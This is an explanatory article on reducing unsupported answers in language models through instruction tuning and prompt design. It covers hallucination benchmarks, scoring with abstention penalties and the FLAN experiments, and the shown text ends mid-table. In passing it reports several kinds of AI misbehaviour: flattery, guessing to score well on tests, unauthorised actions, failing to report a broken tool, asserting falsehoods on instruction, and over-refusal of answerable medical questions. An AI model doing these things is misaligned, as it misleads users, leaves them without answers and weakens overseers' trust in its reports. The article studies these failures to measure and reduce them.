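# Instruction Tuning and Prompt Design for Reducing Unsupported Answers in Language Models

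## Unsupported answers and two ways to reduce them

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one word or part of a word at a time. Some of its claims are false or have no basis in the documents the user gave it, and there is rarely any sign of this in the wording. An answer containing such a claim is an unsupported answer, which researchers and journalists mostly call a hallucination.

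Only a few companies can build a better model from scratch. Everyone else has to work with an existing model, and there are two main ways to do so. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of instructions and the answers it should give. Prompt design leaves the model unchanged and alters its input, including the wording of the request, its division into steps, and the required form of the answer. Either method can reduce the number of unsupported answers, but it can also reduce the number of correct ones, because a model that abstains more readily (by replying "I don't know", for example) will abstain on some questions it would have answered correctly. This is called over-abstention.

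### Training, tuning and prompting

Language models are usually trained in three stages, which *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) sets out in order. The first is pre-training, in which the model processes an enormous body of text and repeatedly predicts the next token, a word or a fragment of one. After its predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The resulting base model has picked up grammar, many facts and some ability to reason, but it only continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as if the text were a quiz sheet.

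Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to respond to requests. Each training example pairs an instruction with a good response, which the model learns to reproduce. When the examples cover many different tasks phrased as instructions, as in Google's FLAN collections, the procedure is called instruction tuning.

Preference training usually comes next. People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. A separate preference model learns to predict their choices, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards responses that the preference model scores highly. The language model therefore learns to produce whatever the raters like. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it flattered people, and explained that it had given too much weight to immediate reactions such as the thumbs-up button, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis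 responde más corto y adula menos* (2026).

After training, the weights stay fixed, and only the prompt, the text the model receives, changes from one use to the next. The prompt may include a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that whoever deploys the model places before the user's message. A library could use one to tell the model to answer only from the catalogue entries supplied and to admit when they contain no answer. Developers train their models to rank such instructions above the user's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra held to this ranking 99.99% of the time in automated tests where a user tried to override the system prompt. These tests measure only which instructions the model follows when they conflict. A model can fully prioritize a system prompt's instruction to abstain if unsure and still be bad at detecting when it should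 be unsure.

### One question, several kinds of failure

Few documents mention Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI. Given the question "When is Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday?", a base model might continue with a date, a paragraph of biography or a question about somebody else. A tuned model will normally give a day and a month, whether or not the date was in its training text. A tuned model with permission to abstain should reply that it doesn't know, unless it can recall the date.

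Telling a model that it may decline to answer often fails to stop it from guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, but only if it knew the date. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, though his birthday is in autumn. Three attempts at one question are too few to measure how often this happens, but they show that a line in the prompt permitting abstention can have no visible effect.

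All these versions of the question are closed-book, meaning the model answers from what it retained in training. If the user pastes Kalai's CV into the prompt, the task becomes grounded answering, which has a different standard. If the instruction limits the model to the CV and the CV doesn't give a birthday, the supported reply is that the CV doesn't include one.

Factuality is agreement with facts about the world, while faithfulness is agreement with the text or instruction the model received. Huang and colleagues illustrate a factuality error with a model that credits Thomas Edison with inventing the telephone. Their example of a faithfulness error is a summary that places the Nile's source in the mountain ranges of central Africa, when the original passage placed it in the Great Lakes region.

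An answer can be true without being faithful to its source, or the reverse. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) give two hypothetical examples in *HalluLens*. In the first, a document states that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars. Asked where they took place according to the document, the model answers Paris, which is true but unfaithful to the document. In the second, a model whose training data stop in September 2023 is asked at the end of 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics. It describes the Tokyo games of 2021, which is false but consistent with its training data. Bang and colleagues would not call the second answer a hallucination, because they use the word only for output that is inconsistent with the training data or the input. They criticise Huang and colleagues for including factual errors in the definition.

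For a reader who acts on the answer, the Tokyo reply is wrong, and by the definition above it is unsupported. The distinction still matters for choosing a remedy. Bang and colleagues point out that abstention prevents invention but adds no knowledge. It is also unlikely to catch the Tokyo error, because nothing in the model's training gave it reason to doubt the answer. An up-to-date document in the prompt could correct the error.

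### Why models guess

Pre-training text does not indicate where a model's knowledge will run out. A model can learn some patterns in the text, such as spelling, well enough to get unfamiliar cases right. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one it hasn't retained, but a date is the likeliest text to follow "was born on" whether or not the model has retained the right one.

Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem by way of an easier task. Imagine a test made half of true statements and half of plausible errors picked at random, where the job is only to sort valid from invalid. Any base model can take the test: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors. The model's rate of error when it generates text then obeys

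$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot \mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta .$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of statements that the model sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration, which is how far the model and the training text differ in the total probability they assign to statements above the threshold. For birthdays the middle term almost vanishes, because each correct date has 364 wrong alternatives. Ordinary pre-training also keeps $\delta$ small, since rescaling the probabilities of a model with a large $\delta$ could lower its training loss. This leaves roughly twice the sorting error. A model that can't distinguish true birthdays from false ones will therefore generate false ones, even if its training text contained no mistakes.

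The size of the effect depends on how many facts are rare. Alan Turing estimated the total probability of things missing from a sample as the share of the sample made up of things seen exactly once. Kalai and colleagues apply the same reasoning to facts. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

This result is about base models, and it still allows for systems that never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system that answers from a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system never hallucinates, but it fails to imitate its training text. Fine-tuning can also move a model away from this imitation, so the theorem can't explain why tuned models keep guessing.

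Kalai and colleagues point to the way developers test models. Most tests mark an answer right or wrong and give "I don't know" the same zero as a mistake. Guessing a date with a one-in-365 chance of being right therefore scores better on average than abstaining. If two models know the same things, the one that always guesses will rank above the one that admits ignorance. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded rubric, but it may still score an admission of ignorance below a passable answer with invented details. Kalai and colleagues propose that the established tests state in each question how confident a model should be before it answers, and deduct marks for errors based on that threshold.

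The point about scores is close to self-evident (the paper calls the proof trivial). The evidence is weaker for the claim that matters in practice, which is that developers tune models towards these scores and so train them to guess. A count of benchmarks can't show how much of any model's guessing comes from them. Preference training could also encourage guessing, if raters prefer a confident reply to an admission that the model doesn't know.

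### What each method changes

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it affects everyone who uses the tuned model, on every kind of question, including kinds that nobody tested. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to make its replies shorter and less flattering. The update reached all free users, and none of them could undo it. The average reply to OpenAI's health questions became about 12% shorter. Infobae found in OpenAI's own documentation that the new version also made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six measures that OpenAI reports, though fewer than the earlier August model. The documentation does not prove that the shorter replies caused the errors.

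A prompt changes one deployment. A developer can rewrite it in a minute without affecting other products that run on the same weights. OpenAI publishes a rare before-and-after comparison, though it concerns unauthorised actions by models operating office software rather than false statements. Adding a written policy on when to ask for the user's approval cut the rate of bad outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For GPT-6 Astra, whose training had already brought the rate down to 3.4%, the same policy lowered it only to 3.0%. The effects of training and prompting therefore overlap, and a prompt that helps one model a lot may do little for its successor.

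Companies use instruction tuning and prompt design together. OpenAI's products include a standing developer prompt meant to stop the model from misreporting its work, and the company removes the prompt to test the weights alone. One such test gives the model a task that needs a web search while the search tool is broken. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol failed to mention the broken tool ten times as often as Astra did.

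Prompts can also increase unsupported answers. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 complies more often than other recent Claude models when a system prompt asks it to assert something it has learned is false, if the falsehood seems harmless.

### Error rates in late 2026

The most useful public figures on closed-book answering come from AA-Omniscience, a test run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The first version had 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. Version 1.1 (October 2026) drops questions that had become too easy, so scores on the two versions are not comparable. The firm reports a net score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, and a "hallucination rate", which is wrong answers as a share of all the questions the model did not get right. A hallucination rate of 11% means that the model gave wrong answers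 to 11% of those questions, not that 11% of all its answers were false.

On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 gets the most questions right, 68%, but its net score is only 46. The table shows these results as shares of all questions and adds GPT-5.5. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model on the older version of the benchmark, but with a net score of only 20.

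| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | first | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% |

*Shares computed from the published scores; rounding takes the last row to 101%.*

Carbon answers fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.1, but only roughly one in fourteen of the answers it gives is wrong, compared with one in four for Fable 5.1. Its coverage, the share of questions that a model answers at all, is also lower, at about 63% compared with 90%. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) took Carbon's score of 54 as a sign that the best models are still far from reliable. However, Carbon lost most of the missing points by not answering fully rather than by giving false answers. The article's headline calls Carbon the model least likely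 to hallucinate, but another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has a lower hallucination rate, at 4%.

A low rate on its own proves little, because any model can reach one by declining nearly every question, however little it knows. In September, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis recorded on the older version was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

Even so, models have improved quickly over the year. When the test was new, in November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate among the leading models, at 28%, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of the 40 models tested gave more right answers than wrong ones. The leader had a net score of 13. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 on the same version of the test. The rankings keep changing, and TecAdmin's *November 2026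 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagships from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all released between 9 and 18 November.

Developers' own reports are harder to use. OpenAI tests factuality on ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged an error. Astra makes "substantially fewer factual errors" on these conversations than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI shows the size of the difference only in a chart and warns that error rates on such hand-picked cases are much higher than in everyday use. Choosing cases that earlier models got wrong probably also makes a newer model look better by comparison.

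Anthropic's figures show that a model's accuracy depends heavily on the questions. Its April 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview, correctly answered 70.2% of SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial guide to that model's system card. On ECLeKTic, a set built from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language, the same model was unsure on 55.2% of the questions and wrong on 12.1%, which leaves about a third right. Newer releases do not always abstain better. Mythos 5.1 abstains less often on closed-book questions than Mythos 5 did and gives more right answers but also more wrong ones, so its net score is slightly lower.

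UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references* reports on an analysis, covered by *Nature*, that tested 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026 with the original prompts for 50 published quirks of language models. Nearly half the quirks had mostly disappeared, and the newest models almost never cited academic works that don't exist. The analysis is a blog post and has not been peer reviewed. Invented references in scientific papers have still become more common since 2023, which Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, attributes to wider use of language models, including older ones.

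## Measuring unsupported answers before changing anything

The public scores above are based on other people's questions, so they don't measure how often a library's own assistant will invent a book. Anyone who plans to tune a model or rewrite a prompt needs to measure the existing system first, on questions like the ones it will face, so that there is a baseline for comparing the new version.

### Choosing the questions

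The best source of test questions is the intended use. For the library, this means past enquiries, with the vague and misspelt ones left in. Some of the questions should have no answer, because without them a system that always replies will seem to work well.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) sorts such questions into six kinds: those nobody can answer yet, those that rest on a false premise, those whose answer may have changed since the model was trained, those that depend on personal opinion, those that leave out a necessary background detail, and those whose meaning is unclear. In one example, a dog owner asks how much prednisone to give at a dose of 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

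Researchers have produced unanswerable questions in bulk by copying maths and science problems that open with background and deleting everything before the final question. Each copy can be compared with its answerable original, and a system that abstains on both is probably reacting to the topic or style rather than the missing information. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) similarly pairs multiple-choice questions, including the correct option in one version and omitting it from the other. An organisation can create such pairs from its own documents by removing the passage that contains the answer.

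Bang and colleagues ask models about things that don't exist, such as a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse. They generate new questions for each test, which keeps the questions out of training data but makes results harder to reproduce.

### What TruthfulQA tests

A ready-made benchmark saves this work, but its score covers only the errors its designers looked for. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) uses 817 questions in 38 categories to catch "imitative falsehoods", false statements that a model produces because they are common in its training text. For example, when asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, answered that you may develop arthritis.

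Lin and colleagues started with questions that some people would get wrong, tried them on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used that experience to write 380 more, without trying them out first. A model's error rate on questions selected this way can't be used to estimate its error rate in ordinary use. The selection also affects comparisons between models. The largest models were generally the least truthful, which Lin and colleagues explain by saying that these models had learned popular misconceptions better. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 predicted seven years of bad luck, while the smallest answered only "You smash a mirror."

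An answer counts as truthful on TruthfulQA if it asserts nothing false, so a model that answered "No comment" to all 817 questions would get a perfect score for truthfulness. Lin and colleagues therefore rate informativeness separately. Their best model was truthful on 58% of the questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%, so more than a third of its answers were truthful but uninformative. A human participant scored 94% and 87% on the same two measures.

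These results are now five years old. Bang and colleagues found that TruthfulQA had become saturated because its questions had entered training data, that some of its reference answers were wrong, and that its metrics penalised models too heavily. They also classified it as a test of factuality, because they don't count a superstition repeated from the training text as a hallucination. A high TruthfulQA score is evidence that a model resists well-known misconceptions, but it has little bearing on whether the library's assistant will invent a title.

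### Right, wrong or abstained

Each response to an answerable question counts as correct, wrong or abstained. Borderline cases need a written rule before anyone looks at the results. *Composition Collapse* (2026), a study of how models combine facts, marks an answer wrong if it leaves out a required part, such as the month when the question asks for month and year. Kirichenko and colleagues count a reply as an abstention even if it answers part of the question, as long as it flags the part that has no answer. Either rule can work, but switching between them halfway through would change the figures even if the model's behavior stayed the same.

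With $C$ correct answers, $W$ wrong answers and $N$ questions in total, the three basic measures are

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{C}{N},\qquad \text{error rate among answered}=\frac{W}{C+W},\qquad \text{coverage}=\frac{C+W}{N}.$$

The error rate among answered questions is a different figure from Artificial Analysis' "hallucination rate".

Suppose two systems take the same 1,000 questions. System A always answers, while system B abstains on a quarter of them.

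| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 700 | 620 |
| Wrong | 300 | 130 |
| Abstained | 0 | 250 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 62% |
| Error rate among answered | 30% | 17.3% |
| Coverage | 100% | 75% |

A has higher accuracy, but B has a lower error rate. OpenAI's models have shown the same pattern. Kalai and colleagues report that on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong because it abstained on 52%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini looks slightly better.

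The error rate among answered questions can mislead too, since the system chooses which questions to answer. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Fable 5 declined 222 of the 1,273 questions in MedQA, a medical test. Counting refusals as errors, it missed 258 questions, for an accuracy of about 80%. It was right on nearly 97% of the questions it answered. On every benchmark where it refused many questions, excluding refusals moved it from last to first among four models. The other three models all answered 215 of the 258 missed questions correctly, so most of the refusals probably weren't due to a lack of knowledge. Each refusal would still leave a user without an answer, so coverage should be reported alongside the error rate.

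Measuring over-abstention requires a second run in which the system must answer every question. The tester then counts how many of the questions it had declined it now gets right. Suppose A and B are the same model before and after a new prompt, and the only change is that B abstains on 250 questions that A answered, 80 of them correctly and 170 incorrectly. The new prompt loses 80 of the original 700 correct answers, an over-abstention rate of 11.4%. On multiple-choice questions, some of these lost answers will have been lucky guesses, so the real loss of knowledge is smaller.

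Unanswerable questions need a separate count, because abstaining is the right response to them. Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the system abstains. Abstention precision is the share of its abstentions that are on unanswerable questions. Low precision suggests that the system abstains too often, although it might have answered some of those questions incorrectly. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* also combines correct answers and correct abstentions into "abstention accuracy", which depends on the mix of questions. If half of them are unanswerable, a system that always abstains scores 50%.

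The test can be even stricter when the prompt includes documents. *RefusalBench* (2025) counts a refusal on an unanswerable question as correct only if the model also identifies the right kind of reason for refusing.

### Putting a price on wrong answers

Choosing between A and B means deciding how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a number between 0 and 1. If the chance of being right is $p$, answering earns on average

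$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

This is positive when $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p>t$. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above $t$. At $t=0$ there is no penalty, and the score is plain accuracy. At $t=0.5$ a wrong answer loses 1 point, which gives the net score that Artificial Analysis uses.

Exams like India's engineering entrance exam and older versions of the American SAT have long used these penalties. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their earlier paper, that giving $t$ points for an abstention and nothing for a mistake creates the same incentives. Models may not follow a threshold stated in the question, however.

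| $t$ | Cost of a wrong answer | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 700 | 620 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 400 | 490 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −200 | 230 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2,000 | −550 |

*The preprint by Kalai and colleagues misprints the penalty at 0.75 as 2.*

The order reverses at $t=0.32$. B gives up 80 right answers to avoid 170 wrong ones, so the two systems tie when $80=170\,t/(1-t)$. The solution, 0.32, is also the share of those 250 answers that were right ($80/250$). Abstaining on a group of questions raises the score whenever the model's accuracy on that group is below the threshold $t$. A system's total falls below zero, the score for never answering, once $t$ exceeds its accuracy on the questions it answers, which is 70% for A and 82.7% for B.

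The value of $t$ depends on how much harm an error does, so it cannot be calculated. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented expansion of an acronym, which is fairly harmless, with a false statement about how much weight a lift can carry. The tester should set $t$ before seeing any results, or report the scores at several values.

Measuring only accuracy can make a useful remedy look like a failure. Kalai and colleagues had four models answer each of the 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, compare the two answers, and abstain if they disagreed. Accuracy fell for all four models, but their net scores rose. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy dropped from 71% to 61%, while the net score, as a share of the maximum, rose from 0.43 to 0.52. These figures imply that wrong answers fell from about 28% to about 9%.

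### Scoring long answers claim by claim

A biography or a report can contain dozens of claims, some true and some false, so one mark for the whole text tells you very little. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split each text into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information. "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes" contains two. A person or a model then checks every fact against a chosen source, such as Wikipedia. If a response $y$ contains $n_y$ atomic facts and the source supports $s_y$ of them, its score is

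$$f(y)=\frac{s_y}{n_y}.$$

A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it responds to.

The method assumes that support is never debatable, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies meet these conditions fairly well, but an essay on economic policy would not. On biographies, human checkers gave the ChatGPT of the time a score of 58.3%, ranging from about 80% for the most frequently mentioned people to 16% for the rarest. A baseline measured only on famous people will therefore make a model look much better than it is. Precision also fell towards the end of the texts, which a test with only short answers would not show.

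FActScore measures how much of a text is supported, and a model can raise it by writing less. Min and colleagues give one example of a biography of Mary I of England that is almost entirely accurate but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. They leave abstentions out of the average and advise reporting the abstention rate and the number of facts per response alongside the score.

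Later work has not always kept this definition. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, count a refusal as fully supported, so a model that refused every request would score 100%. They fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, on answers stripped of claims it couldn't reliably recall, then asked it for 500 biographies. It refused 252 times. In the biographies it wrote, 56.2% of the claims were supported, but its FActScore was 76.4. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data gave 4 refusals, 36.0% of claims supported and a FActScore of 34.1.

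Without the refusals, the scores are roughly 52 and 34. The method still helps, but the gain shrinks from 42 points to about 19. The total number of supported claims also fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561. Becker and colleagues warn against reading the score as better factual writing at equal coverage. They also found that almost all the refusals concerned people about whom the ordinarily tuned model had made things up, so many of the refusals were probably the right response.

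The score also depends on how it is averaged. Min and colleagues average over responses, whereas *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore, describes the score as all supported facts divided by all facts generated, which gives long responses more weight. Other tests have similar loopholes for refusals. According to *Eywa* (2026), a paper on long-term memory for AI agents, a scorer in the style of the LoCoMo memory test can give credit for refusing a question that has an answer. The paper's corrected score gives such refusals zero.

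### Errors by automatic judges

Human checking cost Min and colleagues about $4 per biography, so most testers use another language model as the judge. These judges make mistakes, often in one direction. When ChatGPT judged facts with Wikipedia passages in front of it, it scored ChatGPT's own biographies as 65.1% supported, while human checkers scored them at 58.3%. Without the passages, it scored them at 90.1%. Most of its errors were unsupported facts that it marked as supported.

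Abstentions are also hard to judge reliably. The judge in AbstentionBench only has to decide whether a reply is an abstention, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. *Beyond Recall* (2026), a study of AI personalisation, reports that its judges sometimes gave refusals a 2 or 3 instead of the expected 1, especially when the refusals included related facts or named what was missing. The judges also differed in strictness and scored long responses more generously than short refusals. A new prompt that only makes abstentions longer could therefore appear to improve the system.

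Penalties magnify the effect of these mistakes. Suppose a judge marks one in ten wrong answers as right. At $t=0.75$, each such mistake adds 4 points to a system's score, so A's score rises from −200 to −80 and B's from 230 to 282. B still wins, but its lead shrinks from 430 points to 362 because A has more wrong answers and so gains more from the judge's mistakes.

A sample marked by a person shows how far to trust the judge. In *Composition Collapse*, an annotator marks the cases without seeing the judge's verdicts, then reviews the disagreements with both sets of marks to look for patterns. The judge counts as correct if the two agree after this review. This may overstate the judge's accuracy, since the annotator has by then seen its verdicts, so the rate of agreement before the review is also worth reporting.

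### Comparing the same questions before and after

The tester should give the old and new versions the same questions and compare the results question by question, because very different changes can produce the same total. If accuracy on 1,000 questions falls from 70% to 62%, the new version may have lost 80 right answers and gained none, or lost 150 and gained 70. In the second case, far more has changed than the model's abstentions, and someone should read the answers that changed.

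Pairing also reduces the effect of chance. With two separate samples of 1,000 questions, the standard error of that eight-point difference (the typical size of its random variation) would be about 2.1 points. If both tests use the same 1,000 questions, and the second loses 80 right answers and gains none, the standard error is about 0.9 points.

Kalai and colleagues used a paired permutation test for their SimpleQA comparison. The test randomly swaps or keeps the "before" and "after" scores for each question, recalculates the average difference, and repeats this many times. The share of shuffles with a difference at least as large as the real one shows how easily chance could have produced it. That share was less than one in 100,000 for the changes in both accuracy and net score. Becker and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the per-question differences by size and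 suits scores that vary by degrees, such as the share of a biography that is supported.

Neither test helps if the developer wrote the new prompt while looking at the test questions. Lin and colleagues forbid adjusting prompts or settings on TruthfulQA's examples, and a private test set needs the same rule, with a separate batch of questions for drafting. Running the unchanged system twice also helps, because many models give different answers to the same question on different runs. A real improvement has to exceed at least the number of questions that switch between right, wrong and abstained across those two runs.

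## What instruction tuning on many tasks changes

After measuring a baseline, a developer often first chooses between an openly available base model and a version already tuned on instructions. The tuned version is much easier to use, but it is harder to establish whether it also makes fewer unsupported claims, because the best-known experiments on instruction tuning counted correct answers and scored an abstention the same as a wrong answer.

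### Turning datasets into instructions

Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google built one of the first large instruction collections for *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021). They took 62 existing datasets, for tasks such as translation, sentiment analysis and reading comprehension, and rephrased the examples as requests. This took much less work than writing new examples, because the datasets already paired inputs with correct outputs. For each dataset they wrote ten templates, which are fixed wordings with gaps for the data. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for example by asking the model to write a film review instead of judging one.

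A translation dataset might contain the English sentence "The dog runs." and its French equivalent, "Le chien court." One template turns the English half into the request "Please translate this sentence to French: 'The dog runs.'" The French half becomes the target answer, which the model learns to reproduce one token at a time. For an instruction $x$ and a target answer with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$, the usual training loss is

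$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct next token, given the instruction and the answer so far. Suppose each French word is one token and the model assigns the three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11 = 1.02. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which would reach zero only if the model assigned every word a probability of 1.

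This formula doesn't measure truth, so if a target answer contains a false date, the loss falls as the model learns to produce that date. Even true target answers can do damage when they contain facts the base model never learned. This training also doesn't teach the model to abstain unless some target answers are abstentions.

To keep large datasets from dominating the mixture, Wei and colleagues used at most 30,000 examples from each dataset and sampled datasets in proportion to their size, counting at most 3,000 examples for each. A dataset with 30,000 examples therefore came up as often as one with 3,000. They tuned LaMDA-PT, a base model with 137 billion weights, on this mixture and called the result FLAN. The tuning took about 60 hours and less than 2% as many training steps as the pre-training.

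To find out whether FLAN had learned to follow instructions in general, the researchers sorted the datasets into twelve types of task and left a whole type out of tuning before testing on it. For example, the version tested on closed-book questions had seen no closed-book dataset during tuning. This is stricter than leaving out only the test dataset, since two quiz datasets can be almost the same task, but it meant training a separate model for each type.

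The instructions themselves mattered. When Wei and colleagues tuned the same model on inputs and outputs without instructions, so that an entire input might be, for example, "The dog runs.", its average score on four unseen types of task was 37.3, compared with 55.2 for FLAN. Putting the name of the task and dataset before each input raised the average only to about 47. Varying the wording of the instructions mattered much less, as ten templates per dataset were hardly better than one. Adding more datasets of each type raised scores by almost 10%.

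### The 2022 collection

*The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) describes a much larger successor, Flan 2022, which pools several public collections and contains more than 1,800 tasks. Google used it to tune the T5 models, which it released as Flan-T5, and the far larger PaLM, which researchers later tested on medical questions.

Flan 2022 mixes three kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only the instruction, a few-shot prompt adds a few worked examples, and a chain-of-thought prompt asks for the reasoning as well as the answer. The collection also inverts some tasks, so that the model has to write the question for a given answer, or the exercise that a given piece of code solves. For datasets that had no inverted tasks, the researchers added three inverted examples for every ten ordinary ones.

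To weight the sources, they left out one at a time and gave more weight to those whose removal lowered the scores most. They also relied on their own judgement to set the final weights.

Longpre and colleagues measured the effect of each ingredient by removing it and tuning a T5 model with 3 billion weights on what was left. The table gives the results on MMLU, a 57-subject exam that they kept out of the tuning data.

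| Tuning data | MMLU, zero-shot | MMLU, few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Full Flan 2022 | 50.3 | 52.4 |
| Without chain-of-thought tasks | 47.5 | 46.9 |
| Without few-shot prompts | 47.3 | 38.7 |
| Without balanced sources | 45.4 | 45.8 |
| Without added inversions | 41.7 | 41.2 |

Inversion had the largest effect on the zero-shot score, though it made almost no difference on tasks in the tuning data. The paper also claims that mixing prompt forms helps with every form, which is slightly too strong, because the model did three points better on zero-shot reasoning problems when its tuning data had no few-shot prompts.

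### What the accuracy gains measure

Instruction tuning raised FLAN's scores on closed-book questions, but on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, worked examples in the prompt helped the base model about as much. Given only the question, the base model got 18.4% right on TriviaQA and FLAN got 55.0%. On Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches, the score rose from 3.2% to 18.6%. With ten worked examples in the prompt, the base model reached 55.1% on TriviaQA without any tuning. FLAN with its own worked examples scored 57.2%, only about two points more. Most of the answers were therefore already in the base model, but it lacked a clear sign that the next piece of text should be a short answer.

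These scores count exact matches with the reference answer. The other 45% of FLAN's TriviaQA replies may include wrong answers, abstentions and correct answers worded differently. The score doesn't separate these, so it can't show whether FLAN made fewer false claims than the base model.

Another of FLAN's results is more relevant to unsupported answers, although Wei and colleagues don't discuss it in those terms. FLAN scored 79.5 on SQuAD, a reading test in which the accompanying passage answers every question. It scored 40.9 on SQuAD 2.0, which adds questions that the passage can't answer and uses them for half of its test set. A model that did equally well on the answerable half and tried to answer everything else would score about 40. FLAN may have abstained on a few questions and lost points elsewhere, but its score is what one would expect from a model that almost never abstains. The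 base model scored lower, at 11.1 zero-shot and 34.9 with examples.

Instruction tuning didn't help everywhere. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tests of common sense and pronoun resolution, probably because many of the tests were laid out as unfinished sentences, which a base model can already complete. Tuning also lowered the scores of models with 8 billion weights or fewer on unseen types of task. Wei and colleagues suggest that small models use all their capacity to learn the tasks in the mixture. This looks less like a general rule after the Flan 2022 experiments, in which a 3-billion-weight T5 kept improving on unseen tasks as the researchers added training tasks, up to the full collection.

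Longpre and colleagues report that Flan 2022 beat earlier open collections by 3 to 17% on unseen tasks, but the smallest gain in that range, 3.3 points, comes from tasks that were in the tuning data. On tasks outside it, the difference from the best rival ran from a loss of 1.9 points, on a set of hard reasoning problems, to a gain of 17.6 points on few-shot MMLU. These figures all compare tuned 3-billion-parameter models with each other, so they show which collection is best to tune on but not what tuning does to a base model. They also measure only task accuracy. A model that gets 17 more exam questions in a hundred right does make fewer false claims, but accuracy doesn't measure whether it has learned when to abstain.

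InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022, went through preference training as well as fine-tuning, so comparing it with GPT-3 on TruthfulQA or on summaries of a supplied text measures their combined effect. Longpre and colleagues left human feedback out of their experiments. They note that it had produced strong results on open-ended requests but weakened performance on many traditional language tasks, a loss researchers call the "alignment tax".

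### Seven tuned models and their base models

A more direct test compares a base model with its tuned version on tasks chosen to expose unsupported answers. *The Hallucinations Leaderboard* (Hong, Gema and colleagues, 2024) did this for seven tuned versions of four open base models. It gave each model a faithfulness score, averaged over nine tasks, and a factuality score, averaged over six.

| Base model | Tuned version | Faithfulness | Factuality |
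|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat | +0.8 | +2.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | −0.8 | +11.3 |
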